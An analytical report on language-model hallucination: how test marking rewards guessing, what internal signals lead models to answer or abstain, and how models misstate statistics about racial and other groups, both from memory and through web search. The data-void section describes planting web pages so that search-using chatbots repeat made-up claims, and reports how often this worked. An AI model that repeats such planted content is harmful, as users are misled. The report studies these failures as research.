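Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a guess breaks even when its chance of being right equals t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A guess with a 0.4 chance of being right then earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so abstaining is better.

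| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 40% confidence | Average score of a guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

How tests are marked matters because developers use the scores to choose their data, their training methods and the version they release. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth, WildBench, gave little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

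The *Nature* version tests whether marking could discourage a company from making its model more reliable. Kalai and colleagues added a simple check to four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty.

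| Model | Right answers, without and with the check | Wrong answers, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% |

The check removed a third of Claude's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other three models'. It also lowered all four models' accuracy scores, so a company that ranked its models by accuracy would reject it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the marking scheme in each question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. When there was no penalty, they told the models never to abstain and used the check to pick the better of two answers.

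The models were still overconfident when told the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 or 9 and no check, all four scored below zero, worse than if they had abstained on every question. The experiment supports the claim that a useful check lowers a model's accuracy score. It does not show whether companies would build more reliable models under a different marking scheme, because Kalai and colleagues did not train any models on one.

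### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This is easier to understand as a guess rate, the share of the model's failures in which it stated something false.

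| Model | Effort setting | Date | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | December 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | December 2026 | 4% |

The October and November figures come from the firm's articles on new models, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

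The guess rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the test in December 2026, got 79% of the questions right. Its net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% wrong. Its guess rate is therefore 12 out of 21, or a little over half. A model can also have a low guess rate and know little, since one that never answers has a rate of 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

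Guess rates have fallen a long way in a year. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, which covers the firm's earlier tests, gives a guess rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which answered 54% of the questions correctly. By the same arithmetic, about 40% of its responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. Those tests used an older set of questions, and the firm removed the easiest ones in October. Small differences between results from the two versions therefore mean little, but a fall from 88% to 4% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

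All the large models in the table have learned many facts, yet some guess more than ten times as often as others on questions they fail to answer correctly. This difference between companies fits the view that guessing depends on how developers train and select models. But the companies have not published enough for outsiders to say which changes in training caused it.

Scoring has also begun to change. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, even the best models scored slightly above 0, giving about as many wrong answers as right ones. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, the firm's overall ranking of models now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low guess rate. Guessing can therefore lower a model's position in a prominent ranking. Such penalties were rare when Kalai and colleagues reviewed the field.

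### Signals inside the model

The scoring argument treats a model as a test-taker and does not cover how its network arrives at an answer or an abstention. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network involved. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, using answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions either had no definite answer or came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

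Before a model writes its first word, it scores every possible word. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among words that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". The sign of the difference matched whether the model answered (positive) or abstained (negative) in 97.6% of cases.

The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the networks carried information about which questions they could not answer. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher difference about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the model was about to answer them anyway.

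Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components of the network that lead it to answer or abstain. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and tuned the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing all of them open and then while pushing all of them closed. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted the push, about 5% of all components in the typical model. Components that favour answering tended to come early in the network, and those that favour abstention came late, when support for an answer was often already too strong to overturn.

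Amplifying the early components almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the late ones, even a thousandfold, did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. However, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favour answering, far more abstentions turned into answers than answers into abstentions. They conclude that these components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

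*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, and that internal signals for a familiar name switched this default off. The model said that Michael Jordan played basketball, but declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, whom the researchers had made up. When they switched on the signals for a familiar name, it said that Batkin played chess. The model made a similar error without any interference. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named one he did not write, apparently because it recognised his name but had no reliable memory of his papers.

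That mechanism could also affect statistics about groups. The word "Algerian" appears many times in every model's training data, but the burglary rate of Algerians in a particular city may never appear there. If a familiar nationality switches off the default in the same way as a familiar person's name, the model will tend to supply a number. The Anthropic study tested people's names, so applying its findings to nationalities is a guess.

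The two studies disagree about whether abstention comes first or last, perhaps because they used different models and questions. Both found that a model can contain a signal that it lacks the answer and still give an answer. Developers of detection software try to read such signals. Neither study shows that test marking caused the weakness. Nguyen and colleagues also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, which would include questions about any group statistic that someone has published but the model has not learned.

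### Objections and limits

Some writers go further than Kalai and colleagues and regard hallucination as inevitable. Lauren Leffer's 2024 article in *Scientific American* is headlined *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for models straight out of pretraining. A program with a list of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use as a chatbot. Other theorists they cite have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or leave out some valid ones. So a model can avoid false figures only by answering fewer questions.

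Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that people would soon abandon a chatbot that often admitted it was unsure, and that estimating uncertainty for every answer would take more computing power. Google now sells models with guess rates of 4% on AA-Omniscience, which weakens the argument that users would leave, but the benchmark's specialist questions don't show how often these models abstain in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own proposal, that real users rarely state how confident they want an answer to be.

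Retrieval avoids part of the problem, because a figure missing from the training text may be on a web page. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but point out that right-or-wrong marking still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful, as happens in a data void.

The theory does not explain false figures that a model copied from its training text. It assumes that text is error-free, to show that bad text is not the only cause of false statements. Kalai and colleagues mention copied errors as "garbage in, garbage out" but do not treat them formally. The figure of 45.07 for Sierra Leone's average IQ is such an error. Repetition helps keep a model from inventing a country's capital, but if many pages repeat a false figure, the model may learn it as firmly as a true one and state it rather than abstain.

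The theory also can't predict which group an invented figure will disfavour. If group A's true offending rate is 1% and the model has never seen it, the formula treats 0.2% and 7% as the same mistake, although the first makes the group look more law-abiding than it is and the second makes it look less so. Even if a model makes more errors about small minorities because fewer figures about them exist, the wrong figures could be mostly too high, mostly too low or evenly split. To find out, researchers have to ask models about different groups and compare the answers with real data.

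## Experiments without search: which way errors about racial groups lean

Several experiments have tested which way models' errors about groups lean when the models have no web pages to read. The results depend heavily on the subject. Models exaggerated differences between US political parties, understated or reversed some real differences between racial groups, and described biological differences that do not exist.

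### A formula for exaggerated differences

In 2016 the economists Pedro Bordalo, Katherine Coffman, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer published a mathematical model of how people exaggerate differences between groups. In the model, people see a trait as typical of a group if it is more common there than elsewhere, even if most members lack it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) give the example of red hair in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*. About 10% of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with less than 2% of the world's population, so people overestimate how many of the Irish are redheads.

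The formula for the believed rate in group A is:

E_believed(A) = (1 + γ)·E(A) − γ·E(B)

- E(A) and E(B) are the true rates or averages in the two groups.
- E_believed(A) is the rate that a person or a language model believes.
- γ (gamma) is the strength of the exaggeration.

Suppose the true rates are 12% in group A and 8% in group B, and γ is 0.5. The believed rate is 1.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = 14% for group A and 1.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 12 = 6% for group B, so the gap doubles from 4 points to 8. In general, the believed gap is 1 + 2γ times the true one, so a γ between −0.5 and 0 shrinks the gap, and a γ below −0.5 reverses it.

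| γ | Believed rate, group A | Believed rate, group B | Believed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 6% | 8 points |
| 0 | 12% | 8% | 4 points (true) |
| −0.5 | 10% | 10% | None |
| −0.75 | 9% | 11% | 2 points, reversed |

Economists and psychologists call this the kernel-of-truth model because the exaggeration starts from a real difference. If the true rates are equal, no value of γ produces a gap, so the formula can't account for stereotypes that have no factual basis. The formula is also only a rough description, since a γ above 2 would give group B a negative rate in this example.

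A model may learn from ordinary language which traits go with a group without learning how common those traits are. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) point out that people accept the sentence "mosquitoes carry malaria" although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes do. They estimate that "some" fits better than "most" or "all" in about a fifth of such sentences.

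Jeoung and colleagues tested the formula on political parties. For the true averages, they used surveys in which Democrats and Republicans gave their own positions on subjects such as health insurance and defence spending, mostly on a scale from 1 to 7. They then asked six language models to place each party on the same scales. Survey respondents had also done this, so the models can be compared with people. A separate questionnaire covered moral values such as loyalty and fairness.

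| Who judged the parties | γ, policy positions | γ, moral values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| People | 0.44 | Not available |

All six models exaggerated the policy differences more than people did. If the same γ applies to both parties, people estimated the gap at 1.9 times its real size, and GPT-4 at 2.8 times. These are averages with a wide spread. For Qwen2.5 72B, the standard deviation on policy positions was 1.75, more than twice the average.

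Part of the exaggeration may come from the questions. The surveys asked voters for their own opinions, but the models were asked to place "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party", whose official positions can be further apart than those of their voters. People were also asked to place the parties, so this doesn't explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

The party results show that a model can exaggerate a real difference, but researchers have to test race separately. People choose a party largely because of their opinions, so you can infer a lot about what someone thinks from their party. Developers also train models to be careful about race, and probably take less care over whether a model overstates the Republican position on defence spending.

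### Ranking racial groups on US statistics

In *FACT-OR-FAIR*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) collected 19 US statistics on subjects such as poverty, crime, education and life expectancy. They gave six models the definition of each statistic and asked which group had the highest or lowest value. For race, the options were Asian, Black, Hispanic and White.

Huang and colleagues also wrote questions about individuals. In one scenario, a supermarket security guard judges which of four people is least likely to have been involved in a recent shoplifting incident, knowing only their names, ages, genders and races. The researchers wanted accurate answers to the factual questions but random choices in the scenarios, because a group's rate does not show what one member did.

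| Model | Factual questions on gender, % right | Factual questions on race, % right | Scenarios, fairness score on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91.1 | 52.8 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 96.7 | 47.2 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 44.4 | 97.7 |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7 | 44.4 | 97.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 96.3 |
| Random answers | 50 | 25 | 100 |

Every model did better than chance on race, but the best was right only slightly more than half the time. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and factual recall has improved a lot since then, so current models would probably score higher.

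Some of the errors may lie in the answer key. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low scores on race partly reflect the different racial definitions that organisations use. The ranking of groups by death rate can also depend on whether one adjusts for age, and the definition they gave the models didn't mention age. They told the models that "crime rate" meant the ratio of reported crimes to population, but they calculated it by dividing the number of offenders in FBI data by the group's population. Those data leave out offenders whom the police never identified, so the answer key covers only recorded offenders.

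The scores also don't show which way the errors lean, because a model lost the same mark whether it wrongly named Black Americans or White Americans for a statistic. The models tended to repeat their answers, right or wrong, partly because Huang and colleagues had turned off the randomness in the models' word choice. A user who asked such a model again to check a wrong answer would usually have got the same one.

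The reassuring fairness scores in the scenarios don't rule out bias. A model scores well if it chooses the groups equally often, or if it chooses the same mix of groups for the "most likely" and "least likely" questions. A model that always picked the Black person, whatever the question, would get a perfect score.

The models also answered the scenarios less fairly when the question included a group statistic, which they used to judge individuals. Huang and colleagues added a sentence stating which races had the highest and lowest rates. When asked who was most likely to fit the statistic, the models then chose a person from the highest-rate race 44% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

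### Does accuracy conflict with even treatment?

Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can't be both fully accurate and fully even-handed. They measure even-handedness with an evenness score based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. The score is 1 if a model names all the groups equally often and 0 if it always names the same one. If a question has k options and the model is right a share a of the time, the highest possible score is:

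evenness = −[a·ln(a) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / ln(k)

The proof relies on the fact that accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers across groups. A model that is right 70% of the time names the correct group in 70% of its answers, so its answers are most even when the other 30% are divided equally among the remaining groups. With four options, each remaining group gets 10%, and the formula gives (0.250 + 0.691)/1.386, or about 0.68. A model that is always right scores 0, and only one that is right a quarter of the time can score 1.

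But this limit applies to repeated answers to one question. A model can correctly name the group with the highest poverty rate every time, then choose at random when someone asks which of four strangers is poor. It would get full marks for accuracy on the factual question and for evenness on the scenario, while staying within the limit on both. Huang and colleagues apply the limit to each kind of question separately. Their gender results come close to this, since GPT-4o answered 96% of the factual questions correctly and had a fairness score of 98 in the scenarios.

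So the proof doesn't show that a company has to make its model less accurate about groups to make it fairer to individuals. The two goals can still conflict in practice if training that discourages stereotypes also makes a model avoid or distort true figures.

### Crime and job stories that reverse the statistics

Stories written by models show one sign of such distortion. In *Evaluating Gender, Racial, and Age Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), Mirza, Kulkarni and Jadhav had four models write 2,400 stories about people who had committed one of six crimes, including robbery, fraud and murder. The models then classified the characters by race, and the researchers compared the results with FBI data.

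Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B portrayed offenders as White more often, and as Black less often, than the FBI data show. They typically deviated from the data by 19 to 24 percentage points. The Black share of offenders was off by 45 points in Claude's murder stories but by only 3 in its robbery stories. Gemini 1.5 Pro deviated most, by 45 points on average. Mirza and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction of Gemini's error, reporting in one place that it under-represented White offenders and in another that all four models over-represented them.

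They also collected 8,000 stories about people in 20 occupations and compared the characters' gender with US labour data. They did not test race in this part, but the results show how inconsistent the direction of a model's bias can be.

| Occupation | Men in US labour data | Men in Gemini 1.5 Pro's stories | Men in Claude 3 Opus's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 80% | 1% | 0% |
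| Chief executive | 69% | 6% | 0% |
| Butcher, farmer | 72–73% | 95–100% | 100% |

The models exaggerated the real male majority among farmers but reversed the real male majority among software engineers, so no single value of γ describes both. Developers may have trained the models to counter well-known stereotypes about executives and engineers but not those about farmers, though the experiment didn't test this.

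The wording of the prompts could also have affected the results. Mirza and colleagues asked for "inspiring" stories about the occupations, which may favour women who succeed in fields dominated by men. Their crime prompt said that race should not play a role but that the story had to mention it "so that my government can help them". The results also may not apply to factual questions, because a model that makes most of its fictional robbers White might still give the correct figure when asked for it.

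### Simulated patients in 2026

In a more recent experiment, *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) described a person's race, gender identity, income and relationship status to four inexpensive models and had them fill in a depression questionnaire as that person would. He told them to make their numerical answers realistic by basing them on how statistically likely each symptom was for someone from that group. The models were GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, and two released in December 2025, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7.

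Keough collected 28,800 responses to a depression questionnaire from models simulating patients and compared them with a large US health survey. On the questionnaire's scale of 0 to 24, every simulated group that he could check scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high. About 18% of the simulated patients reached the usual threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of real adults.

The gaps between groups are more informative here, because an error that raises every group's score equally does not change them. The last column of the table applies the kernel-of-truth formula to Keough's figures.

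| Comparison | Real gap | Simulated gap | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.33 | −0.13 | −0.70 |
| Hispanic minus White | +0.24 | −0.03 | −0.57 |
| Asian minus White | −0.76 | −1.07 | 0.21 |
| Low income minus high income | +2.02 | +4.75 | 0.68 |

Black and Hispanic Americans have slightly higher depression scores than White Americans in the survey. When the simulated results are averaged across models, both gaps are clearly smaller than the real ones and statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 reproduced about two-thirds of the Black–White gap, while Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 reversed it, giving White Americans the higher scores.

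The models reproduced the lower scores of Asian Americans and exaggerated the difference somewhat, although this could be due to chance. They more than doubled the gap between rich and poor. Part of that increase comes from a mismatched comparison, because Keough's low-income patients were also on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Real adults who are both poor and on Medicaid score 3.29 points above those with high incomes. Using that gap as the benchmark lowers γ from 0.68 to about 0.2.

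These models therefore did not always exaggerate racial differences. A health service that used their simulated patients for planning could miss a real need among Black and Hispanic patients, and a search for offensive stereotypes would not reveal this harm. But the differences the models missed were small, about a third of a point or less on a 24-point scale, so the result doesn't show that models would also miss large ones.

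In an earlier study, *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suggest one reason why a model may portray a group badly. In the summer of 2023, they asked four models to answer questions as members of various groups and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people, some answering as themselves and others imitating a group they did not belong to. When the question was what life is like for members of a group, the models' portrayals of White people were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race in writing, so text that mentions it often comes from other people. The study covers opinions and experiences, but stereotyped statistics could enter a model in the same way.

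### Medical differences that do not exist

The clearest cases of models making false claims about Black people in particular come from medicine. For *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions, five times each, between May and August 2023. Two doctors checked every answer for discredited claims about race.

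All four chatbots described a difference in skin thickness between Black and White people. No such difference exists, so the kernel-of-truth formula, which exaggerates real differences, can't produce this error. Some of Claude's answers gave biological reasons for a supposed difference in pain threshold, whereas GPT-4 correctly denied the difference all five times. All four chatbots correctly rejected the idea that White people have larger brains.

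Other errors came from real medical practice. Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys work. A widely used formula raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients, which could make a diseased kidney look healthier than it was. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended a formula that doesn't include race. Two years later, some answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 still included it, with false claims about Black people's muscle mass as the justification.

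GPT-4 also wrote that "normal" lung function is 10–15% lower on average for Black people than for White people of the same age and size. Older reference studies recorded differences of about that size. Calling the lower readings "normal" is a problem because they can result from pollution, poverty or untreated illness, and a doctor who expects them may miss a disease. When Omiye and colleagues left race out of the question about lung capacity, none of the chatbots mentioned race.

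These are probably mostly source errors, since models learn from textbooks and web pages that predate the new guidelines. But Omiye and colleagues also noticed that models had invented several equations for kidney and lung function. *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, a 2024 study, examined medical reports that GPT-3.5 wrote about 200 patients. The model added unfounded details to some patients' histories according to their race, such as a safari trip in South Africa for Black men.

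In 2024, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* repeated parts of these tests, putting the nine questions to Google's medical models, Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. The results were better but still mixed. Med-PaLM 2 gave sound answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetic basis of race, but some of the earlier faults remained in other answers.

Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, compared Gemini Pro and GPT-4 with 222 medical students and trainee doctors from an earlier study. All rated 11 false statements about biological differences between Black and White people. Gemini Pro rated 24% of the statements as at least possibly true, the trainees 12% and GPT-4 9%. The difference between GPT-4 and the trainees could be due to chance.

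Deb and Rodman also had the models and trainees rate the pain of Black and White patients. Average ratings did not differ by the patient's race. But raters who accepted more of the false statements were less likely to give Black patients a high rating. The researchers found no sign that this pattern differed between people and models.

Tests of disease rates don't consistently find errors in one direction either. *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* cites a study in which GPT-4 overestimated how common prostate cancer, high blood pressure and HIV are among Black patients, but came close to the real figure for colon cancer. The paper's own test of three chatbots did not find that they over-represented Black and Hispanic patients across all types of cancer.

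Companies have since replaced all the models in these medical tests, so the error rates are of historical interest. The kidney example still matters because it shows how a model can keep recommending a practice that specialists have abandoned. When medical guidelines change, many older pages remain in the training text.

### Less information about the smaller group

A model can also come to favour one group over another with no stereotype to draw on. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to associate rare bad behaviour with small groups, even when it is equally common in large ones, an effect called illusory correlation. Mai, Shao and colleagues tested nine models and 100 people for this effect in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026).

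One experiment used two invented communities of animals, which ruled out any racial stereotype. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so 69% of the deeds were good in both. The task was then to choose a teammate from one of the communities. Someone with no preference would choose the smaller community half the time.

| Who chose | Chose the smaller community |
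|---|---|
| People | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5% |
| Average of nine models | 15% |

A slight preference for the larger community can have an innocent explanation. Twenty-six reports are better evidence than 13, so a cautious chooser might reasonably pick the community with the longer record. If the chooser starts by treating every possible share of good deeds as equally likely, the estimated share is 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller.

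Mai and colleagues ran a version that makes this explanation less convincing. They changed the larger community's record to 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones, slightly worse than the smaller community's. The same method now favours the smaller community, by 66.7% to 65.4%, but GPT-5.2 still chose the larger one 69% of the time, and GPT-4o 78%. When both records were equally long, GPT-5.2 chose the community with more good deeds 71% of the time, so it could use the proportions in that case.

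The choices don't show how much better the models judged the larger community to be. A model that judged it only slightly better might still choose it nearly every time. The effect was also weaker in a similar test with two companies. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from no preference.

If the result carries over to people, small minorities would be at a disadvantage because less text exists about them. Mai and colleagues gave the models all the information in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same thing happens with facts a model learned in training.

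### Whether the facts change with the person asking

These experiments all varied the group in the question, but a model might also give different facts to people from different groups who ask the same question. Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ConsistencyAI* in November 2025, with 25 models and 15 topics, including crime rates among illegal immigrants. They wrote descriptions of 100 imaginary Americans, covering age, sex, home, job and cultural background, and had each imaginary person ask for five facts on every topic.

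Software then scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The average was 0.86, and scores ranged from 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Grok 4. Immigrant crime was the second most consistent topic, at 0.88, behind the US trade deficit at 0.92. The cost of housing was the least consistent, at 0.82, so answers can vary even when a topic isn't politically sensitive.

Some variation is random, because a model can answer the same person differently each time. To measure this, Banyas and colleagues had one imaginary person ask about genetically modified food 100 times. For 20 of the 25 models, the answers varied less in this test than they did between different people. When the researchers compared only the organisations and other entities named in the answers, this was true of 14 models, about what one would expect by chance. The emphasis of the answers seems to have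 changed more from person to person than the sources did.

Most of the examples Banyas and colleagues describe concern age. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave users under 21 simpler answers about the US–Mexico border, comparing border documents to a library card. Qwen3-Max began with law enforcement for a group of users with an average age of 39, and with geography for a group with an average age of 21. The researchers did not break down the results by race, so the results can't show whether Black and White users received different facts.

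The similarity score is also a poor measure of accuracy. A model that gave all 100 people the same false crime rate would look perfectly consistent. Two sentences that differ only in a number can also have almost the same score, so the software might not detect the difference if one user read that the rate was 2% and another read 20%.

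## Experiments with search: how false figures enter from web pages and user wording

Retrieval can correct a language model by supplying a figure it never learned, but it can also supply a wrong one. Commercial systems with retrieval answered only 63% of the questions in one 2024 benchmark without hallucinating, according to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on conflicts between retrieved information and a model's memory. A false statistic about a group can enter an answer through the pages the search finds, the model's summary of them, or the user's question.

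### From a police table to an answer

In the invented town, group A has 10,000 members and accounts for 100 of the 550 offenders. Suppose these numbers come from a police table for 2019. A research paper takes its figure from the table, a blog post takes it from the paper, and an AI-generated answer takes it from the blog post.

| Text | Wording | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Police table | "Recorded offenders, 2019: group A, 100 of 10,000 residents; group B, 450 of 90,000" | Nothing |
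| Research paper | "In one town's 2019 police data, group A made up 18% of recorded offenders" | The size of each group |
| Blog post | "Group A is behind 18% of crime, research shows" | The year, the town that supplied the sample, and the word "offenders" |
| AI-generated answer | "About 18% of group A are involved in crime" | The correct denominator |

The answer turns a rate of 1% into 18%, even though nobody in this chain invented a number. The paper is accurate, and the blog post is careless. A reader who follows the answer's link will find "18%" on the blog and could easily take that as confirmation. The model can't calculate the true rate from the blog post because the paper had already left out the 10,000.

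### Data voids

A search engine looks for pages that match the words of a question. Someone curious about group A might type "are group A criminals", which matches a blog post that uses those words more closely than a police table headed "recorded offenders by ethnic origin". Pages that put a group's name next to an insulting trait may also come disproportionately from people who believe the two are connected, since statisticians seldom write that way.

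*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) describes how White nationalists exploited this by publishing material around the phrase "black on white crime", so that a search for it led to their pages. The material influenced the man who murdered nine people at a Black church in South Carolina in 2015. He was using an ordinary search engine, which did not generate answers with AI.

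Google described data voids on less harmful subjects in its May 2024 account of AI Overviews. Besides the satirical article about eating rocks, it mentioned jokes from discussion forums, such as advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google said it had since limited the use of satire and user posts that could mislead. A data void explains why the model read a poor page, but not why the system wrote an answer from it instead of showing only links. Google addressed this by adding restrictions on which searches get an overview.

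Guerra and colleagues created 56 data voids to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They invented harmless claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, and checked that the web had little or no information about most of them. They then put one page about each claim online and asked each system about it in three tones, which gave 504 answers.

The planted content, or a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers. Of the 149 answers that repeated the content, only 40 included a warning or a hedge. The other 109, or 22% of all the answers, repeated the made-up content without either. On an ordinary results page, a user might notice that the only hits are an unknown blog and a forum thread, but a written answer hides this.

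The wording of a search also matters. In the experiment, adding two phrases from the planted page to a neutral question raised the share of answers containing or linking to planted content from 31% to 39%. A person who searches for a slogan word for word is more likely to find the pages of whoever coined it.

None of the 56 claims was a group statistic, and most searches about real groups return at least some sound pages, so we can't use the 31% to estimate how often such searches go wrong. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that data voids were relatively scarce in its collection of searches, though Google showed no warning for some of them. The paper treats its estimate as a lower bound for search engines in general, because Google has worked publicly on the reliability of its rankings and other search engines may do worse.

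### Pages that contradict the model's memory or each other

Most searches return more than one page, and the pages often disagree. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict each other. A page can also contradict what the model learned in training, as when a model learns the invented town's police table and later retrieves the blog post.

According to *ConflictRAG* (2026), a conventional system joins the retrieved pages and passes them to the model, which may write an inconsistent answer without mentioning that the pages conflict. More elaborate systems mainly check whether each page is relevant. That check does little to catch false group statistics, because a blog post titled "Is group A criminal?" is highly relevant to a question about crime in group A and may still be wrong.

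*Don't Pick a Winner* tests methods for settling such conflicts on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question the same and changes only the information the model receives from a database of facts. Any change in the score must therefore come from that information, which may be right, wrong, missing, or a right and a wrong version together. Each existing method did well with either right or wrong information, but not both, because it had a fixed rule about which side to trust.

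Suppose that the retrieved page is right for 80% of questions and the model's memory for 60%, and that their errors are unrelated. A model that always follows the page will replace a correct memory with a false claim in 12% of cases (0.2 × 0.6). A model that always relies on its memory will give a false answer despite a correct page in 32% of cases (0.8 × 0.4). Following the page is the better rule here, and its advantage grows for obscure figures that the model is unlikely to have memorized, but a data void is also most likely for those figures.

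In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether 13 models with public weights consider the reliability of a source. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, place or organisation that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They attributed each table to a government office, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user, and measured how much the attribution changed the model's choice. They used 7,440 pairs of tables and presented each pair in both orders.

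The models took the source into account. Eleven of the 13 favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual, and the overall ranking put government first and newspapers second. But repetition could reverse this preference. When the same social media user's table appeared twice and the government's once, all 13 favoured the social media version.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift from the original preference |
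|---|---|
| Two identical tables from one user | 30 points |
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points |
| One table that named two users | 6 points |

The number of times a text was repeated had a much larger effect than the number of people behind it. On the web, this could favour a false figure that many sites have copied from one another, such as Richard Lynn's national IQ estimates. If three websites reprint the blog post about group A, a model may count them as three pieces of evidence and the police table as only one.

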